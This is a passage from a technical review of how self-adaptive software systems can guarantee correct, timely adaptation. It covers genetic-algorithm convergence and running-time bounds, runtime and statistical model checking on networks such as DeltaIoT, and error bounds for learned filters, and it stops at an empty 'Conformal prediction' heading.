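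After an unexpected change, Kinneer and colleagues filled the first generation of a search with variants of the old plan. This search scored 0.962, against 1.000 for a search from scratch, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). They had expected old plans to be a good starting point, but the plans were long, and evaluation time grows exponentially with a plan's size, so the search spent its time scoring them. The team then cut off the slowest evaluations, made half the starting plans random, and used small pieces of the old plan instead of the whole plan. These changes raised the score to 1.112. Cutting off slow evaluations also raised the score of the search from scratch to 1.044, so part of the gain did not come from reuse.

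The grammar for these plans rules out malformed trees, but it allows a plan that tries to start more servers than exist. The planner can penalise such steps without excluding them, but the tuned value of this penalty was zero, so only the simulated profit and a small penalty for length discouraged them.

### Convergence without a deadline

*Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (Rudolph, 1994) proves that a standard genetic algorithm does not converge to the best candidate, even if it runs forever. Mutation can flip any combination of bits, so every population has some chance of turning into any other in one generation. The algorithm therefore keeps losing the best candidate and finding it again. As a simplified example, suppose it loses the best candidate with probability 0.2 per generation and finds it again with probability 0.1. In the long run, it holds the best candidate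 in 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or one third, of generations.

The remedy is to store a copy of the best candidate found so far, so that the search cannot lose it. In the example, the chance that the search has not found the optimum after t generations is 0.9ᵗ, which is about 0.5 per cent after 50 generations and tends to zero as t grows. Rudolph proved that the standard algorithm with such a copy converges to the optimum.

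Rudolph also explains why this has little practical value. A finite set of candidates can be searched completely in finite time, so a method that lists them all also succeeds in the limit. The theorem also assumes that the fitness function stays the same. In a network like DeltaIoT, the function changes, so the stored candidate's score can go out of date. The assumption is still common. For example, *Estimate Hitting Time by Hitting Probability for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) analyses algorithms whose transition probabilities are constant over time and whose fitness never decreases.

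### Expected running times

The number of candidates the search has to evaluate is the useful quantity for deadlines. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) calculates this number for the simplest evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1) EA. The algorithm holds one string of n bits. In each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy is at least as fit.

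On the easiest standard problem, OneMax, the fitness is the number of ones. Suppose that i bits are still zero. The copy is better if exactly one of them flips and nothing else changes, which happens with a probability of at least i/(en), where e is about 2.718. The average wait for an improvement is then at most en/i steps. In the worst case the search has to wait for every value of i from n down to 1, so the expected running time T satisfies

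E[T] ≤ en(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n),

which grows like e·n·ln n. For 100 bits the bound is about 1,410 evaluations, a tiny number compared with the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings.

A harder problem can reverse this advantage. Suppose that the fitness is the number of zeros, except that the string of all ones has the highest fitness. The search climbs to the string of all zeros, and from there it can improve only by flipping every bit at once, which has probability 1/nⁿ per step. A space of 4,096 options, the size of DeltaIoT's, needs only 12 bits, but the expected wait would be 12¹², or about 8.9 trillion evaluations, while trying every option would take 4,096. Lehre and Oliveto note that nⁿ is also the order of the worst case for any fitness function on n bits, because every string has a chance of at least 1/nⁿ of turning into the best one at each step.

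A low expected running time does not guarantee that a search will meet its deadline. For example, a search that takes 1 second in 99 per cent of runs and 901 seconds (about 15 minutes) in the rest takes 10 seconds on average. If engineers know only the average, they can use Markov's inequality, which states that the probability of a running time of t or more is at most E[T]/t. The risk of missing a 100-second deadline is therefore at most 10 per cent. For a 10-second deadline, the bound is 100 per cent, which is uninformative.

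Restarts give a stronger guarantee. By Markov's inequality, a run given twice the expected time fails with probability at most 1/2, so k independent runs of that length all fail with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. For ten runs, this is less than 0.1 per cent. For a single run of the same total length (20 times the expected time), Markov's inequality guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 5 per cent. On the 100-bit OneMax problem, the ten runs would take about 28,200 evaluations.

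Knowing more about the problem helps even more. For OneMax, *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives a bound on the whole distribution of the running time. The running time reaches (1 + δ)en ln n with a probability of at most n^(−δ). For 100 bits and δ = 1, the search therefore finishes within about 2,500 evaluations with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

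All these results require a proved bound on the expected time, and nobody has one for Plato's network or Kinneer's website, so engineers don't know how long each run should be. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) shows that the best cut-off depends on the distribution of running times, but that a universal sequence of run lengths comes close to the best result without knowledge of that distribution. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017) notes that this sequence, Luby's strategy, is slower than the best cut-off by a logarithmic factor, and that badly chosen restarts can be much slower than none. The sequence still provides no deadline, because the best expected time is unknown.

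Proofs about more realistic algorithms also tend to give very loose bounds. Lehre and Oliveto present a theorem about a search that keeps a population and replaces all the parents in each generation. For OneMax with 100 bits and the usual mutation rate, its bound exceeds 70 million evaluations even with the most favourable constants, though the algorithm probably needs far fewer.

### Rugged landscapes and changing workloads

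Whether a real adaptation problem resembles OneMax or the trap depends on its search landscape, which is how fitness varies between neighbouring configurations. *Planning Landscape Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Chen, 2022) examined four real systems in 14 environments, using data on every configuration in search spaces of 2,048 to 16,384 configurations. In all 14 environments, performance tended to improve closer to the best configuration, so following improvements is a sensible strategy.

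But the landscapes were also rugged, with many local optima, which are configurations that no change to a single option can improve. In some environments, more than half of all configurations of the video encoder x264 were local or global optima. This count includes flat areas, where a change makes no difference, but a search can get stuck there too.

The running-time theory shows how many evaluations the search needs to escape to a better configuration. Suppose a system has 16 on/off options and only one configuration is better than the current one. If the two differ in one option, the (1+1) EA needs about 42 evaluations on average to find the better one. If three options have to change at once, it needs about 9,500, and if five do, about 2.1 million, although the whole space has only 65,536 configurations. Populations and crossover can help, but how much depends on the problem.

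The landscape also shifts when the workload changes. *Lifelong Dynamic Optimization for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Chen, 2022) reports that the best configuration in one environment is often a local optimum in another, which is a reason to preserve several good configurations. In *Preparing for the Unexpected*, Gabor, Belzner and colleagues (2018) tested a similar idea in a simulated factory. Their genetic algorithm searched for the shortest route that visited one workstation for each of five tasks, with five workstations available per task. After 50 generations, they disabled some of the workstations at random. By then an ordinary population has usually converged on near copies of one route, so a single broken workstation can spoil nearly all of them. When the algorithm also rewarded variety, performance dropped much less on average after the failures.

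More recent work addresses when reuse is worthwhile. Ye, Chen and Li (2025), in *Distilled Lifelong Self-Adaptation for Configurable Systems*, compared the 50 best configurations under different workloads. For the file compressor Kanzi, several workloads shared many of their best configurations, but for the database H2 they shared hardly any. Their planner, DLiSA, therefore checks whether the configurations it has tried kept roughly the same ranking across successive workloads. If they did, it starts the next search from the most promising past configurations; otherwise, it starts from random ones.

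In tests on nine systems and 93 combinations of system and workload, DLiSA improved performance by up to 2.29 times over four existing approaches and found good configurations up to 2.22 times faster. This partly explains the mixed results of Kinneer and colleagues. However, DLiSA's check compares past workloads with each other, before the search has measured anything under the new one. If the new workload is unlike all of them, old configurations can still mislead the search.

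### Errors in the fitness model

A planner can't try thousands of configurations on the live system, so it scores them with a model. *Using Genetic Programming to Build Self-Adaptivity into Software-Defined Networks* (Li, Nejati and Sabetzadeh, 2023) describes GenAdapt, which uses this approach to relieve congestion in networks that a central program controls. The controller gives each link a weight and sends each new data stream along the path with the lowest total weight. When the load on a link exceeds a threshold, such as 80 per cent of its capacity, GenAdapt has one second to evolve a better formula for the weights. Testing one formula on the network testbed takes a few milliseconds, which is too slow for a large search, so GenAdapt calculates scores from a snapshot of the network, assuming that traffic stays constant in the meantime.

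In experiments, GenAdapt resolved congestion in all 26 synthetic networks, while an earlier method that rerouted individual streams failed in four of them, with probabilities between 10 and 66 per cent. But the way GenAdapt ranks candidates leaves little protection against errors in the snapshot. Once the busiest link is below the threshold, GenAdapt minimises rerouting and delay rather than reducing that link's load further. Suppose one formula loads the busiest link to 79 per cent and another, with slightly longer routes, loads it to 60 per cent. GenAdapt ranks the first higher. If traffic then grows by 5 per cent, the load under the first formula rises to about 83 per cent and the network is congested again, while under the second it reaches only 63 per cent.

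Optimisation therefore tends to use up any safety margin that the fitness function doesn't reward. It also tends to find the places where the model is wrong. In an invented example, a simulator is accurate for all but 10 of 10,000 configurations. For those 10, it reports a packet loss of 2 per cent when the real loss is 30 per cent. The best of the other configurations loses 8 per cent. An engineer who tests the simulator on 100 random configurations has a 90 per cent chance of finding no error. But a thorough search for the lowest packet loss will return one of those 10, because they have the best scores.

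This is a worse problem than ordinary model error, and running the search longer can make it more likely. Engineers can reduce it by requiring a margin, for example by treating 70 per cent as the threshold, or by scoring each candidate under several traffic levels. Both measures protect only against errors of the size and kind the engineers considered.

### Guarantees that hold however well the search performs

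Engineers can still guarantee some properties by building them around the search. One way is to choose an encoding that can't represent a violation. In the factory of Gabor and colleagues, a route is a list of five numbers, each of which selects one of the five workstations for the corresponding task. Whatever crossover and mutation do, each of the 3,125 possible routes visits exactly one workstation per task, in the right order. Plato could have used a similar encoding called a Prüfer code, in which any list of 23 numbers between 1 and 25 describes a tree that connects all 25 mirrors. If Plato had encoded such a tree plus optional extra links, every candidate would have been connected from the first generation. However, a small change to the list can alter many links, which makes the search harder.

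An encoding guarantees only the properties built into it. When Gabor and colleagues disabled a workstation, routes through it were still valid lists, and only their fitness became worse. GenAdapt's grammar similarly ensures that every candidate is a well-formed formula. One example that Li and colleagues give is

weight = (1.5h)² / (1.5h − u)²,

where h is the threshold and u is the link's load as a fraction of its capacity. With h = 0.8, the weight, rounded down, is 1 at a load of 30 per cent and 4 at 60 per cent, as intended. But if the streams on a link demand 120 per cent of its capacity, the formula divides by zero, and at still higher loads the weight falls again, which would attract more traffic to an overloaded link.

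Timeliness is easier to secure, because an evolutionary search can stop at any moment and return the incumbent, the best valid candidate found so far. Chen's lifelong planner takes a similar approach, searching continuously on a model of the system and, at set intervals, sending out its best plan if it has found a better one. To guarantee timeliness, engineers need a limit on how long a single evaluation can take, or a way to interrupt one. Kinneer and colleagues cut off slow evaluations by stopping each generation once three quarters of the plans have been scored, but the generation will still be late if most plans are slow. A timer that interrupts the search would set a limit, provided that the processor always runs the timer on time.

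For the remaining properties, a separate program can check the winning candidate before the system adopts it. Plato took 30 seconds or more to find a good network of 25 mirrors, but a simple program can confirm in well under a second that a given network is connected and within budget. The guarantee then comes from the checker, so it is the same whether random mutation or a language model proposed the candidate. EvoChecker uses a model checker to score candidates during the search, which takes more time than checking only the winner. If the check is statistical, its error limits must also account for the number of candidates it examines. GenAdapt applies its best formula without any such check.

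A check is only as reliable as the model it uses. If it used GenAdapt's snapshot, it would repeat the search's mistake and approve the 79 per cent formula. It should therefore use fresh measurements or more cautious assumptions about traffic. Engineers also have to decide what happens if the winner fails the check or the search finds nothing valid in time. The system can keep its current configuration if that is still valid, but in Plato's experiment it was not, because the broken link had cut off a mirror. A system in that position needs a fallback prepared in advance, such as DeltaIoT's setting of full power and duplicate packets, and engineers have to verify the fallback for the conditions in which the system will use it.

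## Can a system verify each change before making it, and in time?

A managing system that checks adaptation options before adopting them needs a model that matches current conditions and a result before the deadline. The usual method is runtime quantitative verification. The system keeps a probabilistic model of itself, updates the probabilities from monitored data, and enters each option's settings into the model. A model checker then computes how well each option would perform, and the system picks the best of those that meet the requirements. As a typical example, Weyns and Iftikhar cite a 2011 system by Calinescu and colleagues that used a Markov model to choose among service configurations.

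### A robot that picks fruit

*Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) describes a Markov model small enough to check by hand. A robot first positions itself next to a fruit, which succeeds with probability 0.9. If this fails, it abandons the fruit. Otherwise it tries to pick the fruit, which fails with probability x. After a failed pick, it decides whether to reposition itself and try again, which it does with probability r. Positioning, picking and deciding each use one unit of energy.

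Let y be the probability that the robot eventually gets the fruit. It must position itself successfully, and then either pick the fruit or fail, retry and face the same odds again. So y = 0.9[(1 − x) + xry], which gives

y = 0.9(1 − x) / (1 − 0.9xr).

The same reasoning gives an expected energy use of (1.9 + 0.9x) / (1 − 0.9xr). Suppose the managing system can set r to one of four values, and the owners want a success probability of at least 0.8 using as little energy as possible.

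| Retry probability r | Success if x = 0.3 | Energy if x = 0.3 | Success if x = 0.4 | Energy if x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.630 | 2.17 | 0.540 | 2.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.728 | 2.51 | 0.659 | 2.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.804 | 2.77 | 0.758 | 3.17 |
| 1 | 0.863 | 2.97 | 0.844 | 3.53 |

If x is 0.3, the last two options pass and the system chooses r = 0.8, which uses less energy. Suppose the robot then makes 100 more picks and 45 of them fail. Gerasimou and Zhao describe a Bayesian update that treats the earlier estimate as if it came from a certain number of past observations. If the estimate of 0.3 counts as 50 picks, the new estimate is (50 × 0.3 + 45) / (50 + 100) = 0.4. The current setting now fails the requirement, so the system switches to r = 1, the only option that still passes.

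### State explosion and some remedies

The robot's model has six states, but most useful models have far more, because the number of states multiplies with each part added. In DeltaIoT, each mote has a queue that holds up to 60 packets. A model that tracked only the lengths of 15 such queues would have 61¹⁵ states, or about 6 × 10²⁶. Engineers therefore leave out as much detail as they can, but even then exact checking can be slow. When Weyns and Iftikhar timed the model checker PRISM on a simplified model of the 15-mote network, checking one option took 17.45 seconds on average. Checking all 216 options would have taken about 63 minutes, which is much longer than the 9.5-minute cycle.

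One remedy is parametric model checking, which derives a formula at design time, such as the one for y, with the uncertain probabilities left as symbols. During operation, the system only has to insert the latest numbers. However, Gerasimou and Zhao note that extracting a formula can be impossible for complex models or properties. Each formula also applies only to a fixed structure, so if the robot gains a second arm, the engineers need a new formula.

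The system can also cache results and reuse them when the same conditions return. Measured probabilities rarely repeat exactly, so the system has to round them in the unfavourable direction. The robot's success probability falls as x rises, so a result stored for x = 0.31 is a safe answer for x = 0.307, but one stored for x = 0.30 is not. With lookahead, the system uses idle time to verify conditions it expects to meet soon. Incremental checking reuses results for unchanged parts of the model. These methods save the most time when changes are small and predictable, and little after a sudden failure. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) also mentions methods that verify a whole family of configurations efficiently.

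Checking a given controller also takes much less computation than working out a new one. Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, using simulated robots that had to visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Language models wrote the controllers as lists of rules, but the managing system used a controller on a new map only if PRISM had verified it on a model of that map. PRISM computed a lower and an upper bound for each requirement, and the less favourable bound had to meet the threshold. In one example, a worst-case probability of 0.793 was too low for a threshold of 0.8, so the system looked for another controller.

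Checking a stored controller took a median of 2.7 seconds, while generating a new one took 808 seconds. Computing a controller for a single map with PRISM took 15 to 103 times as long as a check. Checking a given controller also requires a smaller model, because the checker can ignore every action that the controller rules out. In a Pac-Man game of 100 moves, the full model was too large to build, but PRISM could check the restricted model, with its 14.1 million states.

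Stored controllers were enough for about 85 per cent of the runs in three hand-picked sequences and about 95 per cent of those in random sequences. If no stored controller passes and the system fails to generate one that does, it postpones the run by default. Postponing is acceptable for a robot waiting outside a building, but not for an aircraft in flight.

### How many simulations are enough?

Statistical model checking avoids building the state space. It simulates the model N times and uses the share of runs in which the property holds as an estimate of the probability. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, show how to calculate N from a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959. The probability that the estimate is too high by ε or more is at most e^(−2Nε²), and the same bound applies to estimates that are too low.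 The probability of an error of ε or more in either direction is therefore at most 2e^(−2Nε²). To keep this below a chosen risk α, the checker needs

N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For the DeltaIoT settings of ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, this gives 2.996 / 0.0002, or about 15,000 runs, regardless of the model's size. Checking 4,096 options would take about 61 million runs. At a tenth of a millisecond per run, that would take an hour and 42 minutes, so a system that used this formula for every option would miss its deadline by a wide margin.

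By this formula, halving ε quadruples the number of runs, but higher confidence needs relatively few extra runs because α appears only inside a logarithm. Weyns and Iftikhar's timings are consistent with this. When they reduced the error from 0.05 to 0.01, the time to check one option rose from 8.37 to 204.22 milliseconds, a factor of about 24, where the formula predicts 25. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent increased the time from 8.37 to only 14.50 milliseconds.

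Some of 4,096 separate intervals will miss the true value. To have 90 per cent confidence that all the intervals are correct at once, the checker can divide α by 4,096. Each option then needs about 56,600 runs, less than four times as many as before.

The system can save many runs by estimating some options less precisely than others. With ε = 0.1, for example, 150 runs are usually enough to reject an option that loses 30 per cent of its packets. Okamoto's bound also requires more runs than necessary. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution. At the DeltaIoT settings, this interval needs just under 7,000 runs in the worst case, when the true probability is one half, and roughly 2,100 when the probability is 0.08.

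The checker doesn't know the probability in advance, so it may recalculate the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This sequential approach needs fewer runs, but Budde and colleagues warn that the stopping rule is unsound, meaning that the intervals can miss the true value more often than the stated confidence allows. The interval narrows as the estimate approaches zero, so if few packets happen to be lost in the early runs, the checker may stop while its estimate is too low, which is the dangerous error for packet loss.

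Weyns and Iftikhar describe this rule in Uppaal-SMC, the checker they used for DeltaIoT, so the true confidence of those results may be somewhat below the nominal 90 per cent.

To reduce the number of runs while remaining sound, the checker can use part of the allowed risk of error for a rough first estimate, then calculate how many more runs it needs in the worst case consistent with that estimate. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead uses a series of intervals that are valid at every sample size at once, so the checker can stop at any time.

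### ActivFORMS on the DeltaIoT network

Weyns and Iftikhar's ActivFORMS verifies the managing system at design time and the adaptation options during operation. Engineers first model the monitor, analyser, planner and executor as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A model checker then proves properties of these models, for example that they never deadlock and that the executor eventually carries out each planned step. This verification took 1.55 seconds on average for DeltaIoT.

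The system then runs these verified models directly on a virtual machine, which avoids the errors that translating them into code by hand could introduce. The proofs hold for the running system only if the virtual machine executes the models correctly, which has been tested extensively but not proved. The proofs also depend on simplified models of the network and the verifier, and cover only the behaviour that those models trigger.

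ActivFORMS checks the options statistically during operation. Weyns and Iftikhar compared it on the real 15-mote network with exact checking in PRISM and with a fixed fail-safe setting of full power and duplicate packets. Each approach ran for 12 hours, with at most eight minutes per cycle for verification.

| Method | Options checked per cycle | Adaptation time | Mean packet loss | Mean energy use (coulombs) |
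|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActivFORMS | 216 | 37 seconds | 4.9% | 12.5 |
| Exact checking with PRISM | about 8 | 8 minutes | 6.1% | 13.3 |
| Fixed setting | none | none | 2.6% | 17.2 |

All three stayed below the 10 per cent limit, and ActivFORMS used about 27 per cent less energy than the fixed setting. Exact checking gave slightly worse results than statistical checking because PRISM could check only about eight randomly chosen options in the time available, while statistical checking gave good estimates for every option. Eight is fewer than the earlier timing would suggest. These were single runs on one network, though, and radio conditions may have differed between them.

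Verification time also limits the size of system that ActivFORMS can handle. From timings of single options, Weyns and Iftikhar calculated that verifying all 1,296 options for a network of 20 motes would take 3.6 minutes, and all 7,776 options for a network of 25 motes would take 26.4 minutes. They could reduce the longer time to 6.5 minutes by relaxing the settings, including raising the allowed error in packet loss from 0.01 to 0.05. They describe the results as slightly less accurate, but an error of 5 percentage points is large when the limit on packet loss is 10 per cent. An option with an estimated loss of 8 per cent could have a true loss of 13 per cent, so only options with estimates of 5 per cent or less would be sure to meet the limit at the stated confidence. Because of these limits, Weyns and colleagues let a neural network decide which options to verify.

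If time runs out, ActivFORMS uses the best acceptable option it has checked so far, or the full-power setting if it has found none. The system always has an option to apply if the timer works and the environment changes slowly compared with the cycle. Weyns and Iftikhar explicitly exclude real-time systems.

### EvoChecker: evolution guided by a model checker

When there are too many options to check them all, even statistically, the system can search among them. Gerasimou, Calinescu and Tamburrelli (2018), in *Synthesis of Probabilistic Models for Quality-of-Service Software Engineering*, present EvoChecker, which searches with a genetic algorithm. Engineers write a model with gaps for the settings that may vary. Each candidate fills the gaps, and PRISM computes its properties, such as reliability, cost and response time. During operation, a candidate that meets all the requirements always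 ranks above one that does not. Among those that meet them, the search favours the candidate with the lowest loss, a weighted sum of the quantities to minimise.

Gerasimou and colleagues compared EvoChecker with an exhaustive search on an underwater vehicle they had cut down to two sensors. EvoChecker's configurations met every requirement, with an average loss within 9 per cent of the best possible, and the exhaustive search took about a hundred times as long. The researchers also tested EvoChecker on a model of a currency-trading system that had about 5 × 10³¹ configurations and had to complete at least 98 per cent of its workflows. In a typical run, EvoChecker restored compliance after each of 13 changes. In the worst change, about half of the available services deteriorated and reliability fell to 72 per cent. The new configuration raised reliability to about 98.5 per cent, but relied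 more on expensive services.

Each search could check up to 5,000 candidates. At the speeds Gerasimou and colleagues measured, a full search would take about two and a half minutes for this trading system and 13.5 minutes for a vehicle with ten sensors. They assumed that changes were far enough apart for the search to finish. Starting from configurations that had worked earlier often improved the results.

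EvoChecker guarantees the properties of the configuration it returns, because PRISM has checked that configuration. It doesn't guarantee that the configuration is the best one, or that the search will find any that meets the requirements. The 9 per cent figure comes from a small case where the optimum was known, and is not a bound for the trading system. Gerasimou and colleagues suggest that the trading system could stop placing orders if the search finds nothing acceptable, so that it doesn't trade on incorrect or stale data.

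### Control theory instead of a list of options

Some changes don't require a search at all. Suppose that a shopping website shows recommendations on a certain share of its pages, and that each percentage point adds b milliseconds to the average response time. The engineers estimate b at 2. At each step, the controller changes the share by the amount that should remove half of the error. If pages take 40 milliseconds too long, it lowers the share by 10 points. The error at each step is then the previous error multiplied by

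1 − 0.5 × b/2 = 1 − b/4.

If the estimate is right, the error halves at each step. If b is really 6, the factor is −0.5, so the response time overshoots the target but still settles. If b is 10, the factor is −1.5 and the errors grow from 40 to −60 to 90 milliseconds. The error shrinks to zero for any constant b between 0 and 8, so the guarantee holds even if b is almost four times the engineers' estimate. The calculation at each step takes almost no time.

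Weyns and Iftikhar describe a 2014 method by Filieri and colleagues that learns a model of this kind and builds the controller automatically. The method provides guarantees about stability, overshoot, settling time and robustness for a single target value, and updates the model when it detects a change.

These guarantees cover a narrower class of changes than model checking does. The setting must be a number that the system can vary smoothly, and changing it must have a roughly proportional effect. The theory doesn't help the system choose between two service providers, and it can't prove that the executor will carry out every plan. The website example also assumes that each change takes full effect before the next measurement. If it takes effect one measurement late, the error shrinks to zero only for b below 4, rather than below 8.

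### The proof is about the model

The main objection to verifying changes at runtime is that the proof concerns the model, and the model may be wrong. Weyns and Iftikhar accept that the selection of options is "only as good as the runtime models" behind it. A system can allow for this by replacing each estimated probability with a confidence interval and accepting an option only if it meets the requirement for every value in the interval. Suppose that 30 of the robot's first 100 picks failed and there is no earlier estimate to combine with this result. The 95 per cent interval for x then runs from about 0.21 to 0.40. With r = 0.8, the success probability could be between 0.76 and 0.84, so the system cannot verify that it meets the requirement of 0.8. With r = 1, the success probability is at least 0.84 throughout the interval, so a cautious system would choose r = 1 and use 7 per cent more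 energy at the estimated failure rate. ProEva, another method that Weyns and Iftikhar review, analyses models whose transition rates are known only as intervals.

The other reply is to keep updating the model. In Weyns and colleagues' account of perpetual assurance, a system continually observes its sources of uncertainty and uses the data to renew its evidence. This can conflict with keeping intervals narrow. With r = 0.8, the robot meets its requirement only if x is below about 0.309. Even 1,000 picks with 300 failures would leave an interval that extends to about 0.33, which is above that limit. By the time the robot has made the many thousands of picks needed to narrow the interval enough, the fruit may have ripened and the oldest data may no longer apply.

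Giving old data too much weight is also risky. If the estimate of 0.3 had the weight of 2,000 picks, 45 failures in 100 new picks would raise it only to 0.307. The setting r = 0.8 would still pass, with a computed success probability of 0.801, but if the true failure rate had risen to 0.45, the real probability would be 0.73.

Neither reply helps if the structure of the model is wrong. The robot's model assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. Suppose instead that 30 per cent of the fruit is out of reach and the robot always picks the rest once it is in position. With no retries, the monitor correctly measures a failure rate of 0.3, and more data would only confirm it. The model then predicts that constant retrying will raise the success probability from 0.63 to 0.863, so the system verifies the change and makes it. The success probability actually stays at 0.63, because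 retrying doesn't bring the fruit any closer. After the change, the monitor would soon record that about 81 per cent of picks fail, and only then would the updated model give the correct figure of 0.63.

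## How strong is a guarantee that rests on a learned prediction?

The fruit-picking robot had only four options to verify. The 37-mote DeltaIoT network has 4,096, and verifying them all takes longer than a cycle, so a learned predictor first discards most of them and the verifier checks the rest. The verifier still guarantees that the chosen option meets the limits in the model, because the system adopts only an option that has passed. But the predictor determines whether that option is close to the best one, and it could discard the only acceptable one.

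### What a learned filter saves and loses

The neural network of Weyns and colleagues predicts whether each option will meet the limits and how much energy it will use. The managing system drops the options predicted to break a limit, ranks the rest by predicted energy use, and verifies them in that order until one passes. In the 37-mote network, this took about 20 verifications on average. The system also verified its random 5 per cent sample, so it could save at most 95 per cent of the time.

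The table compares this method with verifying every option. The times are averages over three sets of goals, and the quality figures are medians over 230 cycles.

| Network | Time saved | Energy use, when minimised (coulombs) | Packet loss, when minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 motes, 216 options | 92.8% | 12.72 instead of 12.69 | 6.90% instead of 6.33% |
| 37 motes, 4,096 options | 94.8% | 66.18 instead of 66.15 | 6.95% instead of 6.33% |

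These losses are small, even though the predictor was not very accurate. In the larger network, its ranking of the options by energy use had a correlation of only 0.22 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect. The options probably differed so little in energy use that a poor ranking made little difference. Losses could be larger in a system whose options differ more.

If the predictor keeps a bad option, the verifier rejects it and the system loses only a little time. Discarding good options is worse, because if no acceptable option is left, the network goes to its fail-safe setting unnecessarily.

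A system that needs only an acceptable option rather than the best one is less exposed to this. For example, the system of Arya and colleagues keeps its current controller whenever PRISM can verify it on the new map. When a system must minimise something, engineers need to know how much worse a filter can make the result.

### Training error, expected error and VC dimension

A predictor's training error is its average error on the data it learned from. Its expected error is its average error over all the cases it will meet, weighted by how often each occurs. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) calls these weights the operational profile. It notes that a classifier's expected error equals a standard reliability measure, the probability of failing on a random demand.

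Engineers can measure the training error but not the expected error, and the two can differ greatly. A predictor that memorises its training data has no training error but may be useless on new cases. A bound on the difference must therefore account for how flexible the learner is.

The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. For a classifier, it is the largest number of points that the learner can divide into two groups in every possible way. A straight line can divide three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but it can't do this for any arrangement of four points, so its VC dimension is 3. A linear function of n inputs has a VC dimension of n + 1. The predictor of Gheibi and colleagues has 85 inputs, so they set its VC dimension, d, to 86.

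Suppose that the quantity to predict lies between 0 and U, so squared errors lie between 0 and U². A theorem by Vapnik states that for m independent training examples, with m greater than d, the training error and the expected error differ by at most

δ = U² √( [d(ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(4/η)] / m )

with a probability of at least 1 − η. Four times as much data roughly halves δ.

### From prediction error to a bound on the decision

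Gheibi and colleagues use this result to bound how much worse the selected option can be than the best one. Their argument has four steps.

1. The training data come from the verifier, whose estimates are within κ of the true values with confidence 1 − α. An error of κ changes a squared error by at most about 2Uκ, so the difference between training error and expected error can be as large as δ′ = δ + 2Uκ.
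2. The square root of the expected squared error is in the same unit as the prediction itself. It is at most e = √(training error + δ′), and the proof treats e as the distance between a prediction and the true value.
3. An option is near-best if its true value is within e of the best. The filter discards every option with a prediction above a cut-off C. If b is the lowest prediction, and predictions are spread evenly within e of the true values, each near-best option survives with a probability of at least p = (C − b)/(2e). With n near-best options, at least one survives with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.
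4. The verifier estimates the surviving options, which adds another error of κ.

The selected option is therefore within e + κ of the best with a probability of at least

(1 − η)(1 − α)²[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

Gheibi and colleagues illustrate the third step with a cut-off of 10 per cent packet loss, a lowest prediction of 7, a prediction error of 5 and 25 near-best options. Then p = 3/10, and the probability that at least one option survives is 1 − 0.7²⁵, which is more than 0.999. If the cut-off is 8, p falls to 1/10. The paper gives the probability as 0.96, but the formula gives 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93.

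The other factors reduce the confidence further. With the verifier at 90 per cent confidence, (1 − α)² is 0.81, so confidence in the whole guarantee can't exceed 81 per cent, however good the predictor is. With η = 0.1 and the lower cut-off, it is about 68 per cent.

### How large the bound is in DeltaIoT

Gheibi and colleagues tested the theorem over 200 cycles of DeltaIoT, using the first 30 only for training. They compared the lowest packet loss among all 4,096 options with the lowest among those the filter kept. The difference was 2.1 percentage points on average and 10.4 at most. With a limit of 10 per cent, a difference of 10.4 points can leave the system without any acceptable option in a cycle that had one. They report that the measured errors stayed within the bound.

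However, the bound is loose at their settings. They use d = 86 and κ = 1 percentage point, and packet loss ranges from 0 to 100. They don't state the number of training examples, but 30 cycles of 4,096 options would supply 122,880. With η = 0.1, δ is about 794 and δ′ about 994. Even if the training error is zero, e is about 31.5, so the bound is roughly 33 percentage points.

More data would lower the bound, but not below √200 + 1, or about 15 points, because the term 2Uκ is 200 regardless of the number of examples. A guarantee that the filter adds at most 15 points of packet loss is of little use to a network that is allowed to lose at most 10 per cent of its packets.

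Even this calculation is optimistic because it treats the training examples as independent. All 4,096 options in a cycle share the same noise and traffic, and successive cycles are often similar. If each cycle counted as one example, there would be only 30 examples, fewer than the VC dimension, so the theorem would not apply. With 200 such examples, δ would exceed 10,000, the largest possible squared error, so the bound would be uninformative.

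The second step of the proof is also weak, because it treats an average error as a limit on every individual error. Suppose a predictor is right for 9,900 of 10,000 options and wrong by 50 points for the other 100. Its mean squared error is 25, so e is 5, but the filter could still discard the best options if they are among those 100. Markov's inequality limits the probability of large individual errors, but only weakly. With e = 5, the probability of an error of 10 points or more is at most 25 per cent, and for errors of 5 points or more the limit is 100 per cent.

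The formula in the third step also requires the errors of the near-best options to be independent. These options are often similar configurations, so the predictor may misjudge them all in the same way. If all 25 options in the example above had the same error, the guaranteed probability that at least one survives would fall from 0.93 to 0.1.

Gheibi and colleagues suggest using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a learner can fit random noise, to get a tighter bound. That could reduce δ, but it would not make the examples independent or turn an average into a limit.

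### Conformal prediction

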